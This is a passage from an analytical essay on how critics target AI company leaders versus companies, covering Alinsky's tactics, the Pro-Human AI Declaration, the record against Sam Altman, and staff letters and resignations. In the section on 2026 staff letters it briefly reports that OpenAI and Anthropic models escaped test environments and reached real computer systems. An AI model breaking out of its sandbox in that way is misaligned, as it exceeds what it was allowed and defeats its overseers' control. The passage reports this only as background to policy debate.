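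The second reason is emotional. Alinsky thought it impossible to build up enough hostility against a corporation, which has "no soul or identity". According to him, the leader of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a radical union federation of the 1930s, understood this, so the CIO always attacked General Motors' president, Alfred "Icewater-In-His-Veins" Sloan, and never the company. Alinsky's own campaign against segregation in Chicago's schools attacked the superintendent, Benjamin Willis.

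The experiments give little support to the emotional reason, because people can get quite angry at companies. Tang and Gray's work even suggests that the CIO chose a poor nickname. When they described a fictional chief executive as "an empty human shell", people thought threats caused less suffering than when the description omitted this phrase.

Open Culture's summary, *Saul Alinsky’s 13 Tried-and-True Rules for Creating Meaningful Social Change* (2017), gives another reason: "people hurt faster than institutions". Alinsky's explanation of the rule does not make that argument. The claim may well be true, but hurting someone is different from getting them to change a decision. The coverage of executive pay must have stung without making much difference.

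The argument about shifting blame is stronger, and it applies to AI companies whose frameworks don't make clear who approved a release. A campaign could wait a long time for such a company to identify the right person. Naming the chief executive puts the burden on the company to explain who else decided.

Alinsky admitted that Willis could fairly have replied that Chicago's neighbourhoods were segregated before he arrived, and that the schools merely reflected this. "I still shiver when I think of this possibility," he wrote. He chose targets partly for their vulnerability. Once the fight began, he thought, a campaigner should treat the cause as entirely right and the opponent as entirely wrong, even if the true balance was 52 to 48.

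That is hard to reconcile with matching each accusation to the evidence for it. It may also be bad tactics in this field, because many of the people a critic of an AI company needs to persuade are researchers, officials and journalists who will check the details. One false claim about what a leader knew would give the company an easy reply. Alinsky's examples also don't show that the nicknames won anything, and a union federation could call strikes as well.

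Campaigners can follow Saul Alinsky's fourth rule, to make opponents live up to their own book of rules, without targeting an individual. Critics already do this when they quote an AI company's safety framework back at the company.

### The same declaration with and without names

In January 2026, faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners met in New Orleans to agree on a joint statement on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of that meeting. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

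The declaration blames "companies" that "race to develop and deploy AI systems". It links to an essay by Altman but doesn't name any executive. One principle would still hold executives personally responsible, through criminal penalties, for systems that cause catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children, but it applies to executives in general. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement of the launch in March, quotes the institute's president as blaming "a handful of billionaires", again without names.

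Ekō, a group that runs online petitions, set out to collect a million signatures for the same text. Its main sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opens by describing Musk, Altman and other billionaires as "racing to see who can conquer AI first". Another Ekō page, *Pro Human Declaration*, accuses the two men of "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated.

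The two texts served different purposes. The declaration needed wording that Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, could all support, and agreeing on principles was presumably easier than agreeing on whom to blame. Leaving out names also made it easier for people inside the industry to sign. By December 2026 the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and might have been less willing to sign a text that attacked his counterparts by name.

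Ekō had to get strangers to stop and fill in a form. Musk and Altman are famous, and a reader who has never heard of a safety framework may already have an opinion about them. But Ekō doesn't accuse either man of a specific safety lapse on its pages, or ask him to do anything he could do alone. It uses their names to recruit supporters. A million signatures would show that the message had spread, and might persuade some legislators, but would be little evidence of whether Altman felt any pressure.

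Ekō named people or companies in only some of its campaign material. Its *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) is a sign-up page that lists the declaration's five themes and blames nobody. On *Say No To Reckless AI*, the group asks governments and technology companies to "hold powerful AI companies accountable". A Change.org petition for the same declaration, *Sign If You Agree*, blames "Big Tech" and "a handful of companies".

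Ekō could have tested whether famous names bring in more supporters by showing these pages to similar visitors at random and comparing how many signed. The test wouldn't have shown whether the names change what companies do. Any gap in the raw signature totals would be hard to interpret, because the pages differ in much more than the names and may have reached different people.

### When the research favours each target

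The case for naming a person is strongest when a critic can prove that the person acted deliberately. Altman's signature on OpenAI's exit terms meets that test. A leader who signed the White House accord and then knowingly broke it would meet it too, and would also have broken a promise made in person.

Naming a person is also worthwhile when a company refuses to say who made a decision. Campaigners can do this honestly by publicly asking the chief executive who approved the release. This gives the campaign a fixed target, as Alinsky advised, without claiming that the chief executive is guilty.

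The company is the better target when the lapse looks like negligence, or when several people contributed and outsiders can't tell how much each did. It is also the safer choice for a critic who wants a fine or a new law, since blaming an individual might reduce support for punishing the organisation. Johnson's result on OSHA press releases is the best available precedent for naming a company to warn the rest of the industry, but it applies only if the accusation is specific and comes from someone other companies take seriously. A ruling by California's Attorney General would resemble an OSHA press release much more than an open letter does.

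A critic can also name both, accusing the company of the lapse and the leader only of what the evidence shows they did. "OpenAI imposed these terms, and Altman signed them" leaves the company responsible for fixing the problem and makes it harder for Altman to disown the terms. None of these experiments tested a sentence like that. Without proof that a leader personally made the decision, blaming the company is the better default, because the one study here that credibly links publicity to safer conduct is about organisations.

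## Compiling a public record against one leader

OpenAI's board made the first serious attempt to build a case against Sam Altman in November 2023. Two watchdog groups followed in June 2025, and two New Yorker reporters in April 2026. A few weeks later, Elon Musk's lawyers presented much of the same material to a jury. Altman still runs OpenAI, though the record against him is now long. It is quite strong on his honesty with colleagues but much thinner on safety lapses.

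### The failed dismissal

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the directors said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. The announcement listed four remaining directors: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

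By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors took Altman back and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever also signed the letter and wrote that he had never intended to harm the company. The next day OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

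The staff's threat to go to Microsoft worked because it was credible, and carrying it out would have left the directors with almost nobody to oversee. But the signatures were a poor measure of trust in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A leader can survive an accusation that some staff believe if they also think removing him would make things worse.

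The directors had told the staff very little in any case. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for them, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, but they did not publish the file. Toner gave the first detailed explanation on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Releasing those examples on the day of the dismissal might have won over some staff, but it wouldn't have eased Campbell's worry about Microsoft.

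The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed the decision, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

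WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding is awkward for critics who cite the dismissal as evidence of a safety lapse. Toner, however, said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a director may stop trusting what a chief executive says about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

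Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI released only the summary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*. The public evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, but a company's own summary of an inquiry into its chief executive isn't strong evidence either.

The episode led to some changes that outsiders could check. Along with the findings, OpenAI announced three new directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. The dismissal seems to have produced more change than anything critics have published about Altman since. But it is hard to attribute these changes to the accusation itself, because a company whose board had just collapsed would probably have made many of them anyway. The new directors had already promised to strengthen governance when OpenAI announced Altman's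 return.

Altman came out of it more secure. He regained his seat on the board, whose members now had good reason to fear another revolt. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and noted that the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. Most of the directors who removed Altman lost their seats, which is a reason to doubt that even a very damaging dossier would lead the current board to act.

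### The OpenAI Files

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He had spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI, Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*. On 18 June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the result as *The OpenAI Files*, a website of more than 50 pages. The site covers four areas of concern: OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

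The evidence came from over 200 sources, including dozens of former employees, according to The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan pointed out that much of it was already public. Johnston had gathered legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports.

The figure of 200 measures how much Johnston collected. The number of people who saw Altman mislead someone is probably much smaller, because the same few witnesses appear repeatedly. The home page quotes Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, on why they did not want Altman to lead the company to AGI. Both quotations come from one article in the Atlantic, published a month earlier.

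Old material can still be worth compiling. The quotations on the home page are dated and linked to their sources, so a journalist or a state official could check the main ones in an afternoon. But the collection can mislead readers who mistake it for new evidence.

The two groups also state that they received no money, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Any dossier on an executive needs a statement like this, since rivals have a motive to fund such dossiers. But the statement covers only the compilers. Jan Leike, whom the home page quotes as saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", left OpenAI for Anthropic. Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies.

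Several of the main witnesses now compete with Altman. Their new jobs don't make their accounts false, and they formed their opinions of him while working with him, but a reader would want to know about the competition. A compiler can easily print each witness's current employer beside the quotation.

The bigger weakness is that the accusations and the demands don't match. In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman of repeatedly lying to directors, self-dealing and refusing to invest in product safety. The release then called for OpenAI to keep its cap on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight, but Altman's resignation would not have met any of those demands.

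Neither the home page nor the press release asks OpenAI to remove Altman. The home page comes closer, asking under the heading "Ethical Leadership" that OpenAI carefully vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest. It doesn't say there who should do the vetting or what result would disqualify someone.

The section on Altman's integrity makes sense as support for the demands about structure when the argument is aimed at regulators, whom Haworth addressed directly. If the chief executive can't be relied on to tell the board the truth, officials have more reason to stop the company from loosening the rules that bind him. But the Files are a poor test of personal naming, because their demands required so little of Altman.

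OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment, so at first the Files didn't get even a verbal response. In August the Midas Project helped organise an open letter asking for more transparency about the restructuring. Encode (2025) announced the letter with more than 100 signatories. OpenAI later subpoenaed Johnston.

In October OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company, on terms agreed with state attorneys general. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns that the Files had recommended keeping. The company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

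OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it had abandoned its original plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The OpenAI Files appeared about six weeks later, so campaigners can't credit them with that decision. The Files may have helped the officials who negotiated the final terms, but so many other groups were lobbying the same officials that nobody could easily isolate the effect.

### The New Yorker investigation

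Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had unpublished documents and access to Altman, both of which Johnston lacked. The New Yorker published their 16,000-word article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", in April 2026. They said on the magazine's radio programme, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had spoken to more than 100 people and, by Farrow's count, to Altman more than a dozen times.

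The documents included the file Sutskever had compiled for the board. Farrow said the reporters had also obtained more than 200 pages relating to a close colleague of Altman's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Dario Amodei had compiled his own memos while working at OpenAI. The reporters summed up the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

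The record depends on an accumulation of smaller stories, because the reporters found no single decisive piece of evidence and said so. Marantz reasoned that if Sutskever's memos had contained such evidence, it would have become public long before. In one story, colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a champion table tennis player and then found he was among the worst in the office. In a more serious one, people alleged he had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required.

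Altman had a chance to answer, and said the table tennis remark was probably a joke. More generally, he described himself as a people pleaser who dislikes conflict and said he had changed over time. When the reporters asked about an early internal discussion of offering OpenAI's technology to competing governments, the company replied that this was one of many ideas and that nothing came of it.

Farrow and Marantz also interviewed many people who defended Altman, and included them in the article. Farrow told the programme that he did not come away seeing Altman as a villain, and that Altman often seems to believe what he says when he says it. Including these defenders is probably the fairest way to handle a case built on character, and it makes the evidence more persuasive because the reporters were evidently willing to print things that helped Altman.

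Rivals, investors and officials kept bringing the reporters damaging rumours about Altman's private life, often presenting them as common knowledge. The reporters spent months checking and found no evidence for the most persistent ones, which is their most useful finding for anyone compiling such a record. They traced some of the material to Musk's intermediaries, a few of whom he had paid. Farrow thought the false claims made the real criticism harder to see.

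Farrow's argument about Altman's honesty rests partly on how often people brought it up. But people in the same industry were also repeating a rumour that appears to be untrue, so the number of people making an accusation can be misleading. The complaints about honesty are better supported because many came from people describing their own dealings with Altman, and some came with documents written at the time. A hundred interviews would be much weaker evidence if most of the people were repeating what they had heard.

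NonZero Newsletter noted that many of the article's sources were also anonymous. Readers have to trust that Farrow and Marantz judged these sources' motives correctly.

Opinions differed on how much the article added. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, thought there was "very little new here". Mowshowitz, who has covered OpenAI closely for years, found a handful of meaningful new details. He thought the article was mostly fair but sometimes presented events so as to make them look suspicious.

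The article made no demands, as journalists usually don't, so a campaigner who cites it has to supply them. Farrow said his main point was that the industry needs to grapple with the consequences of Altman's behaviour. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the two reporters discussed the article with a law professor, and the conversation ended with the question of whether any of the legal issues could change OpenAI's course.

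Altman responded within days in a blog post, written after someone attacked his home, in which he called the article "incendiary". According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled himself with the previous board, and that he was sorry to people he had hurt. This was a fuller apology than the Files ever got, but it was still only a verbal response. Altman apologised for how he had behaved in conflicts and did not say that he had misled anyone about safety.

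In the six months after the article, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and halted the rollout of a new model. The Hugging Face hack explains these steps far better than the article does, since neither had much to do with whether Altman tells his colleagues the truth. Altman was still chief executive in late September, according to a Fortune caption.

### The allegations under oath

Musk's lawsuit came closest to testing these allegations independently. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. He sought tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The trial opened in Oakland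 in April 2026, the month the New Yorker article came out.

Several of the people behind the published allegations now had to repeat them under oath. The jury watched a video deposition from McCauley, who was nervous and at times halting, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In recorded testimony, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever and Toner also testified against him. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, five witnesses in total described Altman as dishonest.

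Murati's testimony also shows why a critic should check the transcript. She said that Altman was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but in Bloomberg's report she says this about Musk. Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake, since Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and the rest of her complaint was about Altman, but a critic who relied on it could accuse the wrong man.

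Altman rejected the accusations when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put them to him. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also acknowledged having "told the occasional lie", as most people could.

Molo raised one matter that outsiders can check in the Senate's record, without having to choose between two people's memories of a meeting. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and did not mention an indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice reported. But the omission concerns money and isn't a safety lapse.

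Campbell came closer to describing one. She testified that OpenAI had closed both of its teams working on long-term AI safety, and that about half of her own team had left the company rather than take another job there. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work. She also said xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety. Her testimony is good evidence about what OpenAI did, but a critic would need more to show that closing the teams was Altman's decision.

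On 18 May, after less than two hours, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advice, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* explained that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not consider the merits. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

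Altman's supporters therefore can't treat the verdict as clearing him of dishonesty. A verdict for Musk wouldn't have proved Altman's critics right either, because it would have shown almost nothing about whether he had released an unsafe model or ignored a warning. If the trial had gone further, the question would have been whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke their promises to him to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Altman's honesty took up hours of testimony because the jury had to decide whom to believe about those promises.

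The trial did improve the evidence. Former colleagues of Altman who might have preferred to stay out of it testified by name, under penalty of perjury. Critics can now cite that testimony for claims that once depended on unnamed insiders. The testimony is also more credible because the most damaging witnesses were these colleagues and not Musk, who runs a competing company and wanted Altman removed.

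### Turning complaints about character into a case about safety

The main accusation against Altman has hardly changed since the board's announcement. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) remarked that the criticisms of both men at the trial were not new. The accusation against Altman began as one unexplained sentence, but a former director's public account, documents from the time and testimony under oath now support it.

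Repeating an old claim is reasonable when the evidence for it has improved or the company has never answered it, and the critic should say which applies. Giving the date each allegation first became public and the name of the original witness would help readers see that the complaints in the Atlantic, the Files, the New Yorker and the courtroom all come from Sutskever. Otherwise, readers may count him as four witnesses, and OpenAI can dismiss the whole collection as old news.

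Altman's character bears on safety because the board can overrule him on a release only if it learns what happened. If he misleads directors, the main check on his decisions stops working. That is a sound reason to doubt whether he should have the final say on releases, but it doesn't prove that he has misused that power on any given occasion.

Toner's statement about safety processes lacks the details needed to prove a lapse. A critic would have to find out which process Altman described to the board, what he said about it, what the staff were actually doing, and whether OpenAI released something that the directors would otherwise have stopped. Some of this may be in Sutskever's file or the trial exhibits. Until someone produces it, critics can accurately say only that a former director says Altman misinformed the board about safety procedures.

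A better-documented claim would also make it easier to choose a demand. If the complaint is that Altman filtered what the board heard about safety, critics could ask him to have the safety staff send their test results straight to the directors, who could later confirm whether the reports were arriving. Nobody can verify that a chief executive has become more honest. Musk's demand for Altman's removal was specific, but Altman had no reason to grant it, and the only board that tried to remove him had failed.

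Critics might have done better to start with a promise and then ask who was responsible for keeping it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which was researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Mowshowitz considers this promise "massively broken", and is angrier about it than about anything in Altman's personality. Because the pledge included a number, OpenAI could respond by publishing how much computing power the team received. If that was far below a fifth, critics could then ask Altman who had set the team's share and whether he had approved it.

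## Letters and resignations by AI company staff

Much of what the public knows about safety inside AI companies comes from staff who signed letters or spoke publicly as they left. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which outsiders could not have found out for themselves.

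### Why people believe insiders

Insiders have seen things that outsiders can't, and they often lose something by speaking. Many AI researchers hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, so damaging the company also damages their savings. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had a large part of his life's savings in OpenAI equity when he supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won (*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). According to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep.

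Critics can lose their jobs too. OpenAI has dismissed some of its safety staff, and Coxon left the industry altogether.

A sacrifice like Coxon's is good evidence that people believe what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. Their jobs also matter, because someone who trains models can describe how the company monitors training but may know very little about what the chief executive told the board. Some insiders also have a new competing interest. By the time Markov criticised OpenAI in court, he was working for Anthropic, one of its main rivals.

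### Leike's resignation and the "Right to Warn" letter

The most quoted line of Leike's posts was that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, but he didn't single out Altman. He asked OpenAI to put safety first, but the request was too vague for anyone to check whether the company had met it.

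Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Less than two weeks later, the company set up the Safety and Security Committee, which can now delay releases. That was a real change, but Leike's posts may not have been the main cause, because OpenAI was also under attack that month over its exit agreements. Things got worse in the area Leike knew best. OpenAI broke up his superalignment team the same week he spoke out, which was the opposite of what he wanted for it.

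In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI but including two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

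The signatories blamed AI companies in general, which they said "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They sought protection for future critics more than the correction of any particular lapse.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to its new committee and an anonymous "integrity hotline". Some of what the signatories wanted has since happened. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and California's SB 53 protects safety staff who warn the authorities. But SB 53 passed fifteen months after the letter, and its protection is much narrower than a right to warn the public.

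Anonymity probably allowed some people to sign who otherwise couldn't have risked it, but it also meant that readers had to take half of the signatories on trust. The named signatories and the three endorsers partly made up for that by vouching for the letter.

### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that mainly gave out grants. Former employees criticized the plan in two documents in April 2025, only one of which accused Altman personally.

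The first was a court filing on 11 April, in which twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to submit an amicus brief, a set of arguments from people outside the case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. Most of the twelve, who included Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, had worked on safety or policy. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company.

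Markov added a three-page declaration of his own, in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity". He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about, and had to do with, the lifetime non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI made departing staff sign. Markov argued that Altman was probably also lying about other important things, such as whether OpenAI was sincere about its charter, which promised to put safety first and avoid a dangerous race. He had come to see the charter as a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealistic people.

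The two accusations need different evidence. A critic can test whether Altman lied to staff by comparing what he told them with the documents he signed. The accusation about the charter is an inference from his character, and a leader who lied about an embarrassing contract might still mean what he says about safety. Markov could fairly say that he no longer trusted Altman, but that alone doesn't show that the charter was a sham.

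OpenAI did not respond to the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit would remain, and that its planned structure would match those of other AI companies such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark cast doubt on the witnesses' motives, and Markov was indeed working at Anthropic.

The second document was an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", which more than 30 people published on 23 April. The signatories included Hinton, Russell and nine former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the court filing. They addressed the letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and sent it to OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). They asked the two officials to halt the restructuring, demand more transparency and ensure the nonprofit kept control.

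The letter's signatories argued on legal grounds that OpenAI's nonprofit exists for the benefit of the public, so giving up control over AGI would violate a duty to the public. They also reminded the officials that OpenAI's own leaders had praised the existing safeguards in 2023. Their case did not require proof that Altman was dishonest, because if they were right, the plan would have been unlawful under any chief executive.

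OpenAI answered with much the same statement as before, including the remark about former employees who now worked at Anthropic. This time the remark did not apply, because none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic. A group that expects an attack on its motives can check its signatories for competitors' employees before publishing.

The signatories also chose their audience well. OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve its restructuring, which it had to finish by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank. The officials could therefore hurt the company just by delaying their decision.

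### What the two states obtained

OpenAI gave up its original plan on 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general then negotiated the terms of a new structure until October.

Under the October agreement, OpenAI accepted about twenty requirements to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. On safety and security, the nonprofit's mission legally takes priority over profit. The nonprofit can appoint and dismiss the new company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI could otherwise have released it.

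The attorneys general meet OpenAI's senior staff four times a year and the nonprofit's board twice a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. The nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, compared with the roughly 10% to 20% it would have received under the original plan.

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator whose group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology opposed the original plan, credits public advocacy with giving the officials the confidence to take on a very rich opponent. Whitmer took part in that advocacy, so he has some interest in crediting it, but OpenAI's account also credits outside groups and state officials. Neither account depends on what Markov said about Altman. The terms deal with shares, committees and notice periods, and would bind Altman's successor equally.

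Former employees were not alone in this. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had written to Bonta two weeks before the April letter, and Musk was suing. The former employees could add first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI had told recruits about its mission, which matters when officials have to decide what a charity's purpose is. It is not known how much this influenced the officials.

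Whitmer considers the result much better than the plan of December 2024, but he calls it in some sense a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI promised when it was founded in 2015. The public's biggest loss was the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI, but they now run until 2032.

He also doubted that the safety committee would use its powers. In November 2025 it consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, who might have to block a product worth billions. Kolter has since testified that the committee delayed some releases. A year after the agreement, campaigners published a report card on how well OpenAI had kept its terms.

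Even so, this is the best example so far of staff helping to win a change that outsiders can check. They made a specific request to officials who could withhold something OpenAI needed, whereas Leike and the "Right to Warn" signatories had addressed companies that were free to refuse.

### Employees and executives sign the same letter

By the summer of 2026, AI staff's main complaint had shifted from OpenAI's structure to the speed of the whole industry. About a week apart, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped their test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies said they had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

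It later came out that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the break-in. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as these details emerged.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Dario Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed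 the letter.

Several of the signatories were executives, so it would have been strange for them to blame an executive. The statement, which Clark reprinted on his website, instead describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This repeats the replacement objection, but here it comes from people who could slow a company down themselves. Amodei could have ordered Anthropic to train its next model more slowly without help from Washington. By signing, he joined the people asking for action and drew attention away from what he could do alone.

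That reading may be a little unfair to him. If Anthropic alone slowed down, its rivals would keep advancing the frontier, and a tool for checking that everyone had slowed would help any leader who wanted to slow down. But a letter that a chief executive can sign along with his staff puts very little pressure on him.

Protesters led by the activist Michael Trazzi marched on the companies' headquarters and demanded that each chief executive formally state that he would pause if everyone else did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called the marches "slightly surreal", because some of the leaders or their companies had already said something similar informally but had not followed up.

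Anthropic had given such hints before the hack. It had urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up with AI. Any claim about what Coxon achieved in September has to take these earlier statements into account.

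### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his first post, he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

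Jacob Coxon accused two companies but no individuals. He came closest to naming anyone in a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He wrote that "many executives and senior researchers" choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". An accusation of saying one thing in public and another in private would normally be a good reason to name someone. Coxon may have wanted to protect private conversations, but without names nobody could ask a particular executive whether the accusation was true.

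Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought AI companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He believed researchers see the danger clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make that choice for everyone.

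Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. He was warning that the company's strategy would lead to a safety lapse, so a critic who cites him as a witness to a specific failure at Anthropic goes beyond what he said.

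His demands were vague. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work. According to the Israeli news site Calcalist, he also wrote that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the posts, like similar ones, left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

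#### Agreement from inside

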